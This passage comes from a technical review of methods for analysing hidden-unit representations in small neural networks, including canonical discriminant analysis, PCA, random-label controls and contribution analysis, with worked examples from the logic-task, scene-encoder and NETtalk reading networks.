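No smaller machine works, because for any two of the six states, some continuation of the stream requires different outputs. The closest pair is R0 and X0. Both output 0, and they give the same next output whichever bit comes next. Only a second 1 separates them, because OR then gives 1 and XOR gives 0. A network therefore has to remember the difference through a step where it doesn't affect the output, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found that simple recurrent networks tend to lose such information.

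Wiles and Bloesch dealt with this by adding "hint" units. Their simple recurrent network had five hidden units, five context units and one output unit, plus five hint units alongside the output unit. During training, the hint units' targets specified the information the hidden layer would need later in the sequence. Errors on these targets changed the weights in the same way as errors on the output. The hints were not used in testing. Wiles and Bloesch call this "programming" the hidden unit representations.

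They trained the network on three sets of 700 random patterns, in which an average of 0.5, 2 and 4 bits followed each function symbol. It then gave the correct output for every training pattern, for all 768 possible sequences of a function symbol followed by eight bits, and for sequences of 50 bits. A network that had only memorised short sequences would probably have failed on the 50-bit ones.

Five runs with different starting weights and training patterns gave similar results. Three learned the training set perfectly, and the other two were still improving slowly, with a worst-case error below 1%. On test data the worst-case error was 7%.

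### Six states along three canonical components

Wiles and Bloesch recorded the hidden activation vectors produced by the training data and labelled each with one of the six states. Six groups in a five-dimensional space allow up to five canonical components, of which they plotted the first three.

A plot of components 1 and 2 shows three tight clusters, one for each function. A plot of components 1 and 3 shows six, because the first component separates the functions and the third separates output 1 from output 0 within each function. Someone who looked only at the two highest-ranked components would have concluded that the network had three states and missed the separation by output.

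Wiles and Bloesch then plotted each step the network took as an arrow in the plane of components 1 and 3, with a separate plot for each input symbol. All the arrows for AND end in the A1 region, wherever they start. Those for OR end in R0, and those for XOR end in X0. An input of 0 moves the activation vector from A1 to A0 and leaves it where it is in the other five regions. An input of 1 moves the vector from R0 to R1, from X0 to X1 and from X1 to X0, but not out of A1, A0 or R1.

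Wiles and Bloesch concluded that an input symbol is better described as an operator on the network's state than as a piece of data, because the effect of a 1 depends on where the activation vector is when the 1 arrives. They also described the reverse view, in which each state is a function of the bits still to come. In state A1, the network still has to check whether all further bits are 1. The answer in state R1 will be 1 whatever bits follow, until the next function symbol. Replacing a function of many arguments with a chain of functions of one argument is called currying, which the paper's title refers to.

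The arrows illustrate this well, but they add little evidence beyond the clusters. The labels came from the finite state machine, so once every activation vector lies in the region of its own label, the arrows between successive vectors must follow the machine's transitions. A stronger test would start the network at chosen points in a region and see where a symbol takes it. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that in networks trained with noise added to the recurrent units, a given symbol took the network from any point in a cluster to the same next cluster.

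### Hints, labels and clusters

The hint units make the separation less surprising. Like the output unit, each hint unit has a flat boundary in hidden unit space, so training the hints pushed the activation vectors into an arrangement where flat boundaries could recover the state information. If the network learned the hints, there had to be axes for CDA to find. The plots confirm that the programming worked, but they can't show that a network without hints would arrange its states the same way.

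The comparison of outputs above shows that such a network would still need six distinguishable states, but it wouldn't need to keep them in tight clusters or on opposite sides of flat boundaries. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) gives an example from recurrent networks trained to recognise patterns in text. A linear classifier could read many states of the corresponding machine from the hidden activations, but some pairs of states were not linearly separable, probably because the network used the same part of the space for a repeated pattern wherever it occurred in the string.

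Wiles and Bloesch made one check that used no labels. They ran a cluster analysis on the activation vectors, applied CDA to the resulting clusters, and got much the same picture as with the state labels. This suggests that the grouping was present in the activations and that CDA did not create it. The separation between the clusters is weak evidence by itself, because CDA will separate almost any clusters that a clustering program has found. The paper describes the check in a single sentence and doesn't give the number of clusters or a measure of how well they matched the states. It also reports no random-label control, though with hundreds of activation vectors in only five dimensions, shuffled labels should produce very little separation.

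The number of clusters would have been useful to know, because a network can have more clusters than the machine has states. The current symbol feeds directly into the hidden units, so the same state may look different depending on how the network reached it. In the logic task, state X0 can follow the symbol XOR, 0 or 1, and 13 combinations of state and latest symbol can occur. CDA with six labels counts these differences as spread within a group and favours axes along which they are small, so a network with 13 clusters could appear as six neat regions in the plot. In *Stability of Internal States*, clustering without labels found eight clusters in one network, which a standard procedure for merging equivalent states reduced to a five-state machine.

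Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, repeated the comparison between labels and clusters on a much larger scale. They trained 1,350 recurrent networks on languages defined by known state machines. They ran each network alongside its machine and labelled every hidden vector with the machine's current state, much as Wiles and Bloesch had done. Linear classifiers, including discriminant analysis, could separate the states in well-trained networks. When four clustering methods grouped the vectors without using the labels, the clusters corresponded to states in most cases.

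These networks had no hint units, so neat regions can evidently form without hints. But the result holds in most cases, not all, and Muškardin and colleagues cite Kolen's early warning that dividing a continuous space into discrete states always loses information.

### One hundred scenes in overlapping regions

Treating each region as a separate state becomes impractical when a task involves many combinations. Wiles and Ollila therefore redescribed the six regions of the logic network as the overlaps of three vertical bands, one for each function, with two horizontal bands, one for each output. Using five bands instead of six regions saves little, so they turned to a task with more combinations.

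Each scene in this task has two locations, each either empty or containing one object. The object has one of three shapes and one of three colours, so there are 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 possibilities for each location and 10² = 100 scenes. The network, a 12-20-12 encoder (12 inputs, 20 hidden units and 12 outputs), had to reproduce each scene at its output. Twelve units are enough for one unit per colour and one per shape at each location, with no single unit standing for a combination such as "red triangle".

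Wiles and Ollila trained the network on all 100 scenes and recorded the 20 hidden activations for each. They first grouped the scenes by colour, ignoring shape and location. If each location is counted as holding red, green, blue or nothing, the unordered pairs of these values, such as "red and green" or "nothing and nothing", give ten groups.

A plot of the first canonical components showed ten distinct clusters. Wiles and Ollila drew four overlapping regions around them, one for each of the three colours and one for scenes with an empty location. Scenes with a red and a blue object lie where the red and blue regions overlap. Scenes with a single red object lie where the red and "empty" regions overlap, and scenes with two red objects lie in the red region alone.

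They then repeated the analysis on the same 100 activation vectors with ten shape groups. CDA produced different axes, and the plot again showed ten clusters in four overlapping regions, now for triangles, circles, squares and empty locations. A scene with a red square and a blue triangle falls in the overlap of red and blue in one view and in the overlap of square and triangle in the other. Neither view is more correct, because each shows how the activations separate under a different set of labels.

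Overlapping regions are useful because a few of them can represent many combinations of properties. If each scene also had a blue or green background, the number of scenes would double to 200, as would the number of states in a finite state machine. In hidden unit space, the background would require only two more regions, which could divide the space along an unused direction. In general, k independent properties with v values each produce vᵏ combinations but need only kv regions. Wiles (1993), in *Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks*, notes that the number of hidden units limits how many regions can overlap independently.

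Wiles and Ollila present the task as one of binding, or representing which colour belongs to which shape. The four-dimensional picture they suggest forming by mentally combining the two plots leaves out this binding. A scene with a red triangle at the first location and a blue circle at the second has the same labels in both analyses as a scene with a blue triangle at the first and a red circle at the second, because both belong to the "red and blue" group and the "triangle and circle" group. The 100 scenes have only 46 different pairs of colour and shape labels. To reproduce the scenes, the network has to distinguish all 100, and it must do so along directions that neither analysis selects for. One way to look for these directions would be to group the scenes by the colour at the first location.

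### Separation without learning

Chance alone is unlikely to explain ten distinct clusters. If the ten labels were shuffled among the 100 scenes, the separation ratio B/S would average about 0.2 over the nine canonical components. The best component would have a higher ratio, but distinct clusters require values close to 1. Wiles and Ollila did not report a random-label control, but it would probably have shown that shuffled labels don't produce distinct clusters.

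Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, trained a simple recurrent network with 20 hidden units to store and repeat pairs of names. A PCA plot of the activations after the second name showed four clusters, one for each second name, with the first names in the same rotational order inside each cluster. Phillips suspected that the network stored the first name independently of the second. He then applied CDA with the first name as the label, and all the points with the same first name coincided to within 10⁻⁶.

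This collapse is weaker evidence than the regular order in the PCA plot. There were only five possible first names and four possible second names, and Phillips reset the context units before each pair, so his 200 training examples produced at most 20 different activation vectors at that step. With so few points for 20 hidden units, even meaningless labels would normally give the same collapse.

The scene network has a different problem, which a random-label control would not reveal. If the inputs have one unit for each colour at each location, adding the two "red" inputs gives the number of red objects in the scene, and the same can be done for green and blue. These three counts place the 100 input patterns at exactly ten points, one for each colour group. The points are the four corners and six edge midpoints of a tetrahedron, with each pair of colours meeting at a midpoint, so the overlapping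 regions already exist in the input.

CDA could find this structure without a network. An untrained hidden layer might also preserve it nearly intact, because a sigmoid is almost linear near its centre and 20 units are more than enough to carry the information. Wiles and Ollila write that the network had learned to use overlapping regions, but they would have needed to compare it with an untrained network to support this claim.

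Such a baseline can be high. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examines transformers, the type of network used in current language models, trained on sequences from two interacting hidden processes. It fits a linear map from the activations to what an ideal observer would believe about the state of each process, and tests the map on held-out data. The fit accounted for at least 83% of the variance in these beliefs before training and at least 99.8% after. Training improved the representation, but a plot fitted to the correct answers would have looked orderly from the start.

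### The number of objects, and a smaller hidden layer

Wiles and Ollila also labelled the scenes by the number of objects, and found that scenes with zero, one and two objects occupied separate regions. This surprised them because the output units represent only individual features, such as a square at the first location, and the task does not require a count. They suspected that the 20 hidden units had spare capacity and preserved input variation that the task did not need. They predicted that a smaller hidden layer would lose such variation, and trained a 12-8-12 encoder to test this. CDA did not separate its activation vectors by the number of objects.

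This is the best evidence in the paper, because the result could easily have been the opposite. Like Elman's fourth sentence, the larger network shows a distinction that the task did not require.

The arithmetic of the task supports their explanation. The number of objects is the sum of the six colour inputs, so it also lies along a straight direction in the input. At each location, the colour inputs and the shape inputs have the same total, either 0 or 1, so the six inputs for a location vary in only five dimensions and the 100 scenes vary in ten. A layer of 20 units has room for a linear copy of all ten dimensions, but a layer of eight doesn't.

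Part of the difference between the networks may come from CDA itself, because 20 dimensions offer more directions in which to separate any set of groups. If the labels were shuffled among three groups of these sizes, B/S would average about 0.20 per component in the larger network and 0.08 in the smaller one. Both values are too low to produce separate regions, but the larger network still has an advantage in the comparison. Also, one of the three groups contains only the empty scene, which is easy to separate from the others.

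The smaller network deserves more space than the paper gives it. If it had encoded the exact numbers of red, green and blue objects along three directions, their sum would have given the total number of objects, and CDA would have found it. The eight hidden units must therefore have represented at least some of the colours differently, perhaps by recording whether red was present but not how many objects were red. Wiles and Ollila show no colour or shape view of this network. Such a view would have shown whether the regions still overlap when the network cannot copy its input.

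### Looking for separate parts without labels

Wiles studied the problem of limited space in 1993 by training encoders with several variables. She analysed one of them in detail. It had three variables, such as colour, shape and size, with 14 possible values each. The network had 42 inputs and 42 outputs, and had to encode 14³ = 2,744 patterns with only six hidden units. A separate pair of hidden units represented each variable, with units 2 and 4 for the first, 3 and 5 for the second, and 1 and 6 for the third. In effect, the network had split into three separate encoders with two hidden units each.

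Wiles read this from the weights and the hidden activations, without CDA. The evidence is stronger than the scene plots, because the weights show which hidden units each output depends on, and because six units can't hold a linear copy of the input. But it comes from a single network, and Wiles had changed the task so that each value switched on a block of seven neighbouring output units instead of one, which made training much easier. The blocks also gave the network information about which values were neighbours, though they did not assign any hidden units to the variables.

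In all these encoders, the input listed the parts of the scene separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, instead trained a transformer on input that combined the parts. They generated sequences from five independent hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They then replaced each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations with its own arbitrary token. The transformer learned to predict the next token from these tokens alone, with no indication that each stood for five symbols.

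A representation of all joint states of the five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, because each process has a three-dimensional state. Representing the processes separately takes only two dimensions each, or ten in total. Wiles and Ollila had claimed this kind of reduction for overlapping regions, and an experiment can now check the number of dimensions.

Shai and colleagues tested whether a network represented multiple processes jointly or separately by counting the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance. A joint representation would need 135. During training the count fell to about ten, with each process in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others. They found similar results in a larger model with 480 dimensions, where a joint representation would have fitted easily, so lack of space does not explain why the processes were represented separately.

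They also fitted linear maps to the known states of each process, but these maps depend on labels, as CDA does. The count of components doesn't depend on labels, and its fall during training also counters the objection that the structure was there before the network learned anything.

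## A reading network that tested both methods

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* (1997), John Bullinaria tested PCA and CDA more severely than either Elman or Wiles and Ollila had, using a network that reads English words aloud. They had published their plots without a random-label control or an untrained network for comparison. Bullinaria repeated CDA with random labels, tried its axes on new words, and compared those axes with the directions that the output units use. Both methods misplaced words that the network pronounced correctly.

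### Three hundred hidden units where thirty would do

The network is a variant of NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg introduced in 1987 to turn text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. A word slides through a window of 13 positions, one letter at a time, and at each step the network outputs the sound of the letter in the middle. The neighbouring letters matter because one letter can have several sounds, like the "i" in "hit" and "pint". Each position has 26 input units, one for each letter. A single hidden layer of 300 units feeds two sets of 38 output units, with one unit per phoneme in each set. Most letters use only one set, but a letter that stands for two sounds, such as the "x" in "box", uses both.

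The training data were 2,998 one-syllable words, whose letters produced 12,744 activation vectors. The network learned every word, including the irregular ones, and gave acceptable pronunciations for 98.8% of 166 made-up words. In this line of work, any pronunciation assembled from parts of the training words counted as acceptable, so "hove" could have the vowel of "cove", "love" or "move" (Bullinaria, 1994, *Representation, Learning, Generalization and Damage in Neural Network Models of Reading Aloud*).

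In the same report, networks with fewer than about 30 hidden units failed to learn all the training words. Bullinaria used about 300 because he wanted to simulate brain damage, and in a realistic simulation, losing any single unit should hardly affect the output.

### Principal components and the word "give"

Bullinaria averaged the activation vectors for each of the 65 main letter-sound pairings, and the first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a study of the original network, used clustering and factor analysis and also found that the main division was between vowels and consonants. The division between vowels and consonants therefore doesn't depend on one network or one method.

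The plot of individual words was less reliable. It placed many exceptions, such as "give", among words with the other pronunciation of the vowel. It also misplaced whole families of words, such as those ending in "-ind". The network pronounced all of these words correctly, so the errors came from the plot.

A cluster diagram had the same flaw. It placed "give" next to "gibe" and "pint" next to "tint", even though the vowels in each pair are pronounced differently. A possible reason is that the words in each pair differ by a single letter, so the network receives nearly the same input for both, and most of the hidden units probably respond in nearly the same way. To pronounce the vowels differently, the network needs only a modest difference along the directions that affect the output units. That difference adds little to the total spread, so PCA need not show it.

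The first three components account for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so even a three-axis view leaves out about three quarters of it. In a second network with only 30 hidden units, the shares were 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, and Bullinaria found the view only slightly better. He blamed the number of components over which the variance is spread. This makes omissions likely, but a larger share would not necessarily have solved the problem, since the PCA view in the eight-point example held 94.1% of the variance and still hid the groups completely. The more basic reason, which Bullinaria also gives, is that PCA ignores the output weights and so treats all hidden units as equally important.

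He also tried multidimensional scaling, which moves points in a plane until the rank order of the distances between them is as close as possible to the order in the full space. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. For a sample of individual words, it was 0.90, compared with 0.83. The exceptions tended to move to the edges of clusters but often stayed in the wrong cluster, and the correlations weakened as the number of points grew. Better-preserved distances are of limited help here because an output unit responds to a point's position along one direction, not to its distance from other points.

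### Canonical axes for a long and a short "i"

CDA's labels can reflect the network's task. Bullinaria labelled each activation vector by whether the vowel was the long "i" of "pint" or the short "i" of "hit". The network had learned this distinction, so this is a favourable case for CDA. He computed the single canonical component from S⁻¹B instead of W⁻¹B, which gives the same axis but makes the eigenvalue B/S.

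With 160 points, the separation was perfect (B/S = 1.0000). Bullinaria then assigned the points to two groups at random, and B/S was again 1.0000.

Bullinaria next used all 511 examples in the training data, 239 long and 272 short. B/S was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones, which overlapped in many places. Despite the higher value for the true groups, the axis failed to classify words and non-words outside the training data properly, even when the network pronounced them correctly.

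He suspected that the axis needed more points, particularly near the border between the two sounds, so he generated 14,766 words and non-words by combining 58 beginnings, four vowel spellings and 58 endings, with or without a final "e". B/S fell to 0.83 and the groups now overlapped. The short-"i" items ran from −0.38 to −0.15 along the axis, and the long-"i" items from −0.46 to −0.23. About 43% of the items (6,282) fell in the range common to both groups.

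| Points | B/S, true groups | B/S, random groups | Expected B/S, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| 511 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 14,766 | 0.83 | not reported | 0.02 |

The last column follows from the number of points and hidden units alone.

### How much separation random labels produce

The result for 160 points follows from counting equations. To put each group on a single value, an axis v and a constant c must satisfy v·x + c = 1 for every point in one group and 0 for every point in the other. With n points and d hidden units, this gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns, which have a solution whenever d is at least n − 1 if the points are in general position. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, call this complete data piling and trace the result to earlier work by Ahn and Marron.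 With 300 hidden units and 160 points, there are 301 unknowns and 160 equations, so infinitely many axes give a perfect B/S, and the points don't determine which one the network uses.

Treating CDA as a regression helps with larger samples. Each point gets a label y, equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The B/S along an axis v is the squared correlation between v·x and y. CDA chooses the v that maximizes this correlation, and so does ordinary linear regression when it predicts y from the activations. For two groups, the B/S of the canonical axis therefore equals R², the fraction of the variance in the labels that the regression accounts for.

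Subtracting the mean from the n labels gives a vector whose entries sum to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Doing the same to each hidden unit's n activations gives another vector in that space. If none of the d hidden units is redundant, their vectors span a subspace of d dimensions. Regression splits the label vector into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and R² is the squared length of the inside part divided by the squared length of the whole vector.

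Shuffling the labels changes the direction of the label vector but not its length. Averaged over all possible shuffles, its squared length is spread equally over the n − 1 dimensions, so each dimension gets a share of 1/(n − 1). The subspace has d of these dimensions, which gives

expected B/S = d/(n − 1).

For 511 points and 300 hidden units, this is 300/510 = 0.59. If we treat the shuffled label vector as pointing in a random direction, the standard deviation between shuffles is about 0.03, so Bullinaria's 0.61 is what chance alone should produce. The 0.61 also suggests that the spare units were not copies of other units, because redundant units would have reduced d and therefore lowered the B/S for random groups.

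When d is larger than n − 1, the activations can span at most n − 1 dimensions, so the formula becomes (n − 1)/(n − 1) = 1. With more than two groups, the formula gives the average over the canonical components, if there are at least as many hidden units as components. The chance values of 0.20 and 0.08 for Wiles and Ollila's scene encoders are 20/99 and 8/99. For a layer of 4,096 units, an analyst would need about 82,000 points to lower the expected value to 0.05.

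### What the random-label control can establish

*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) turned the random-label control into a formal test. The analyst finds an axis from the true labels, projects the points onto it and measures the separation. The analyst then repeats the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels, finding a new axis each time. If the separation for the true labels is among the largest 5%, say, the analyst concludes that the groups differ. The comparison is fair only if every shuffle gets its own axis, because the original axis was fitted to the true labels.

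Their example shows that a false separation can look convincing. They drew two samples of 50 points from the same distribution in 1,000 dimensions and used a standard method to find a direction that separates them. The samples formed two well-separated groups when projected onto that direction, but shuffling the labels produced groups just as far apart.

The result can also depend on how separation is measured. In another example, the two groups had the same mean, but their points followed distributions of different shapes. A test based on the distance between the projected means found no difference, but a test that divided this distance by the spread within the groups found one. B/S also compares distance with spread, so an unusually high value does not necessarily mean that the groups have different means in hidden unit space.

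Bullinaria's 511 points would easily pass such a test, because a B/S of 0.98 is about thirteen standard deviations above the value expected for random labels. But the axis still failed on new words. Passing the test would show that the activations contain information about the two sounds, which was already almost certain because the network pronounced all 511 examples correctly. Many axes can reflect that information, and the test doesn't identify which of them the output units depend on.

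### Separating every item, with the wrong axis

For the 14,766 items, the expected B/S under random labels is 300/14,765, or 0.02. Chance therefore accounts for almost none of the 0.83, and the overlap between the groups must have another cause. Bullinaria tried to remove the overlap by adjusting the axis v in small steps. He added a small multiple of a misclassified point's activation vector to v to raise the point's projection, or subtracted one to lower it, until the axis classified all 14,766 items correctly. B/S fell from 0.83 to 0.73, because CDA had already found the axis with the highest possible value.

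The adjusted axis passed one test that CDA had failed, but failed another. If the axis matched the network's own distinction between the sounds, the items near the border on it should have been those for which the network's output was close to undecided. Bullinaria found a very poor correlation between the two.

The same procedure also found an axis that separated randomly assigned groups without error, with a B/S of 0.49. An earlier paper on the same analysis, Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994), specifies that these were training points, so there were 511 of them, not 14,766. The number matters because a flat boundary in 300 dimensions can separate more than 99.99% of all possible groupings of 511 points. This figure comes from Cover's theorem (1965), which gives the fraction of all groupings of n points in general position that a flat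 boundary can separate in d dimensions. The fraction is one half when n = 2(d + 1), which is 602 points for 300 hidden units, and changes quickly on either side.

We can therefore infer little from the result for random groups about the axis that separated all 14,766 true items. Almost no random grouping of that many points would be separable in 300 dimensions, so chance does not explain the success with the true groups. The poor match with borderline outputs is better evidence against the adjusted axis.

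Bullinaria repeated the analysis on the network with 30 hidden units. The groups again overlapped along the canonical axis, with a B/S of 0.75, and he could again adjust the axis to separate them, which lowered B/S to 0.69. But he could no longer find an axis that separated random groups. Cover's theorem predicts this if he used the same 511 points, because the halfway mark for 30 hidden units is only 62 points.

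### Why the network has no need for compact groups

CDA favors axes along which each group is compact and the groups are far apart. Bullinaria points out that training a network with sigmoid outputs favors only the separation. A sigmoid output is within 0.00005 of its maximum when the unit's total input is 10. If one word gives a total of 10 and another gives 30, the outputs are practically the same, and so is the error that drives training. The two words can therefore stay far apart along the direction of the output unit's weights.

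In a made-up example, two hidden units, whose values can again be negative, feed an output unit with weights (20, 30) and no bias.

| Group | Activation vector | Total of the output unit | Position along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 0.2) | 30 | 1 |
| A | (0.8, −0.2) | 10 | 1 |
| B | (−0.8, 0.2) | −10 | −1 |
| B | (−1.2, −0.2) | −30 | −1 |

The output unit classifies all four points correctly, with outputs very close to 1 or 0. Along the direction of its weights, B/S is 0.8. CDA finds the axis (1, −1), where B/S is 1 because the two hidden units rise and fall together within each group, so subtracting one from the other cancels the variation. (W has no inverse here, but S does, so S⁻¹B can still be computed.) This axis reflects a real property of the activations, but it gives the second hidden unit a negative weight, while the output unit gives it a positive one.

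Both directions put group A on the positive side, yet the angle between them is 101 degrees. An intervention that moves the point (−0.8, 0.2) along the CDA axis to (0.2, −0.8) would give it the same position on that axis as group A, but would lower the output unit's total from −10 to −20. The network would then classify the point as group B with more confidence.

More data would not correct this error, because the variation that CDA cancels is a stable feature of the network. A large sample protects against spurious separation under random labels, but CDA still selects axes along which the groups look compact. Spare hidden units make the error worse, since each one adds a pattern of variation that CDA can add or subtract. Bullinaria likewise blamed variation from units that the task did not require.

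### Projecting onto the output weights

As a simple alternative, Bullinaria projected this network's activation vectors onto the weight vectors of the output units and added the bias. Each projected value is then the output unit's total input before the sigmoid, so a higher value always means a higher output.

To compare the two sounds, he plotted the total for short "i" on one axis and the total for long "i" on the other. Words with the long sound have a positive total for long "i" and a negative one for short "i", and words with the short sound have the reverse. Words with other vowels would have negative totals on both axes. The boundaries of both output units appear as straight lines in this view because their weight vectors lie in its plane. Drawing the axes at right angles causes little distortion because the weight vectors of the 38 phonemes were nearly perpendicular, with an average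 angle of 84 degrees and a standard deviation of 5.

The difference between the two totals gives a single axis that can be compared with the one from CDA. Its B/S was 0.72, lower than the 0.83 for CDA and the 0.73 for the adjusted axis. An analyst who chose the axis with the highest B/S would have rejected this one, although it was the only one of the three taken from the network's own weights.

| | 300 hidden units | 30 hidden units |
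|---|---|---|
| Angle between the CDA axis and the output-weight axis | 113° | 24° |
| Angle between the adjusted axis and the output-weight axis | 63° | 3° |

The sign of a CDA axis is arbitrary, so an angle of 113 degrees may equally be 67 degrees. If the angle is 113 degrees when both arrows point towards the same sound, the network is like the four-point example, and pushing the activations along the CDA axis towards one sound would make the output units favour the other.

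The squared cosine of each angle gives the fraction of one axis's squared length that lies along the other. For 300 hidden units, it is 15% for the CDA axis and 21% for the adjusted axis. For 30 units, it is 83% and more than 99%. A random direction would average 0.3% in 300 dimensions and 3.3% in 30, so the axes in the large network were better than random but still lay mostly along directions that do not affect the two output units. Bullinaria concluded that CDA is more reliable when a network has few spare units. The comparison supports this conclusion, although it involves only one pair of sounds and one network of each size.

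The two plots can look similar even when the angle is large. If Bullinaria measured the B/S values of 0.83 and 0.72 on the same items, the positions along the two axes have a correlation of √(0.72/0.83), or 0.93, because the regression's errors are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the activations. The correlation is high largely because both axes separate long from short. A CDA plot could therefore summarize the two groups fairly and still be a poor guide to borderline words, or to what would happen if someone changed the activations.

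### Borderline words and damage

A network that pronounces every word correctly must separate the sounds along the output-weight directions, so separation in this view is not new evidence. The view is useful for showing which words lie near the border. These included exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours, such as "hive", and "wind", which has two pronunciations. Other words were close to zero on one axis for unrelated reasons. "Been" is borderline between short "i" and the vowel of "deed", and "sieve" has a very rare spelling. When Bullinaria plotted short "i" against the sound "f", which almost never compete, the groups were much further apart.

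He used this view to explain how damage affects the network. In the simplest form of damage, he multiplied all weights and biases by the same number between 0 and 1. As this number shrinks, the activations of all hidden units approach 0.5, so every word moves towards the same point in hidden unit space. At that point the output units' totals are all large and negative, averaging about −50. The words therefore move towards the lower left of the plot along nearly parallel paths, and those that start closest to the border between two sounds tend to cross it first.

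The errors matched the picture. The damaged network mostly mispronounced rare exception words, and when the damage was mild, it tended to give them regular pronunciations. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error. Bullinaria got similar results with four other kinds of damage, including adding random noise to the weights and removing hidden units.

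A sixth kind of damage, capping the size of the weights, did not fit this pattern. The words moved very unevenly, those nearest the border were not necessarily the first to cross, and exceptions did no worse than regular words. Distance from the border therefore predicts errors only when the damage moves neighbouring words in roughly the same way. The plot of the undamaged network doesn't show whether it will, so Bullinaria also had to follow the words' paths under damage.

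### Where output weights are not enough

Output weights were easy to use because the hidden layer feeds the output units directly and each phoneme has its own output unit. If a network instead represents each phoneme by a pattern over several output units, no single weight vector corresponds to a phoneme, and Bullinaria acknowledges that the projections become much less simple. He also discusses contribution analysis, which multiplies each hidden activation by the output weight it passes through and so includes the weights before any choice of axes.

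If there is a further hidden layer, its units apply their own sigmoids, so the effect of moving an earlier activation vector in a given direction depends on where the vector starts. One can calculate the direction that most affects an output for a particular word, but that direction may be different for the next word. In a recurrent network such as Elman's, even a perfect account of how the hidden units affect the current prediction would omit information the network is holding for a later word.

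## Principal components of contributions instead of activations

PCA ignores output weights, as Bullinaria objected, so a unit whose activation varies widely can dominate the first component even if it has no effect downstream. One remedy is contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989. It applies PCA to products of activations and weights.

### Activation times weight

Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe Sanger's method and extend it to networks with several layers. The contribution of a sending unit to an output unit, for one input, is

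c = w · a · s,

where w is the weight between the two units, a is the sending unit's activation, and s is +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. The sign s makes a contribution positive when it pushes the output towards its target. Sanger argued that the product is more informative than either factor, because a large weight does little when the activation is small, and a large activation does little when the weight is small.

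In a made-up example, two hidden units feed one output unit through weights of 1 and 10, with a bias of −5.5.

| Target | Activations | Contributions without s | Contributions with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 6) | (0.8, 6) |
| on | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 6) | (0.2, 6) |
| off | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 4) | (−0.8, −4) |
| off | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 4) | (−0.2, −4) |

The output unit's totals are 1.3, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.3, so it classifies all four inputs correctly. In PCA of the activations, the first component is the first unit, which has 90% of the variance, and the "on" and "off" inputs coincide along that axis. In PCA of the contributions without s, the first component is instead the second unit, which has 92% of the variance and separates the two classes.

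Including s raises the first component's share to 99.6%, but it also introduces a difference between the classes in the first unit, whose activations are the same for both. The unit's signed contributions average 0.5 for "on" inputs and −0.5 for "off" inputs. Because s encodes the correct answer, a plot of signed contributions can separate the classes even where the network does not.

### Networks whose connections skip layers

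Shultz and Elman used contributions because they were studying cascade-correlation, a training method that builds the network as it learns. The network starts with inputs connected directly to outputs, and the method adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit forms its own layer, receives connections from all inputs and all earlier hidden units, and sends a connection to every output. Analyzing only hidden activations would therefore omit the direct connections from inputs to outputs, which perform much of the network's computation.

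Sanger applied his method to a small version of NETtalk. His contributions formed a three-dimensional array (output unit by hidden unit by input pattern), which he cut into two-dimensional slices for PCA, one for each output unit or each hidden unit. Shultz and Elman used a single table with one row for each input pattern and one column for each weight into an output unit.

They ran PCA on the correlations between columns and kept only a few components. They then used varimax to rotate the retained axes so that, as far as possible, each axis depends strongly on some columns and hardly at all on others. Rotation leaves the retained space unchanged, but the new axes are no longer the directions of greatest spread.

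Shultz and Elman trained three networks on each task:

- **Continuous XOR.** The inputs are 100 pairs of numbers up to 1, and the output should be on when exactly one number is above 0.5. Two components gave four groups of 25 points, one for each quadrant of the input square.
- **Comparative arithmetic.** The network adds or multiplies two integers from 0 to 9 and reports whether the result is greater than, less than or equal to a third integer. Addition alone gave two components, multiplication alone gave three or four, and a network that did both gave three. In one network of the last kind, the components had 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance and together separated the answers and the two operations.
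- **Two spirals.** The network has to decide which of two interlocking spirals each of 194 points belongs to. The first two components picked out opposite sectors of the spirals but did not separate one spiral from the other.

Shultz and Elman found that networks trained on the same task made the same distinctions, even though they recruited different numbers of hidden units and gave different components. They took this as evidence that the method captures what the networks have in common.

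The addition networks show why this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In all three, the first component put "greater than" at one end, "less than" at the other and "equal to" in the middle, and the second separated "equal to" from the rest. Shultz and Elman treat the bias as a sending unit. Its activation never changes, so without s its contributions would be constant and would not affect the PCA. With s, they become the targets of the two output units multiplied by constants. PCA of those two columns alone, before any rotation, gives the same two distinctions, and a network with random weights would have such columns too.

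In the spirals task, every point (x, y) on one spiral has a partner (−x, −y) on the other. The inputs and the target both change sign between partners, so the signed contributions from the inputs are identical and don't distinguish the two points. Shultz and Elman noticed that the sign obscured the solution and suggested leaving it out, since a network has no access to targets when it processes an input. Without the sign, however, the analyst can no longer tell helpful contributions from harmful ones.

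### Correlation matrix or covariance matrix

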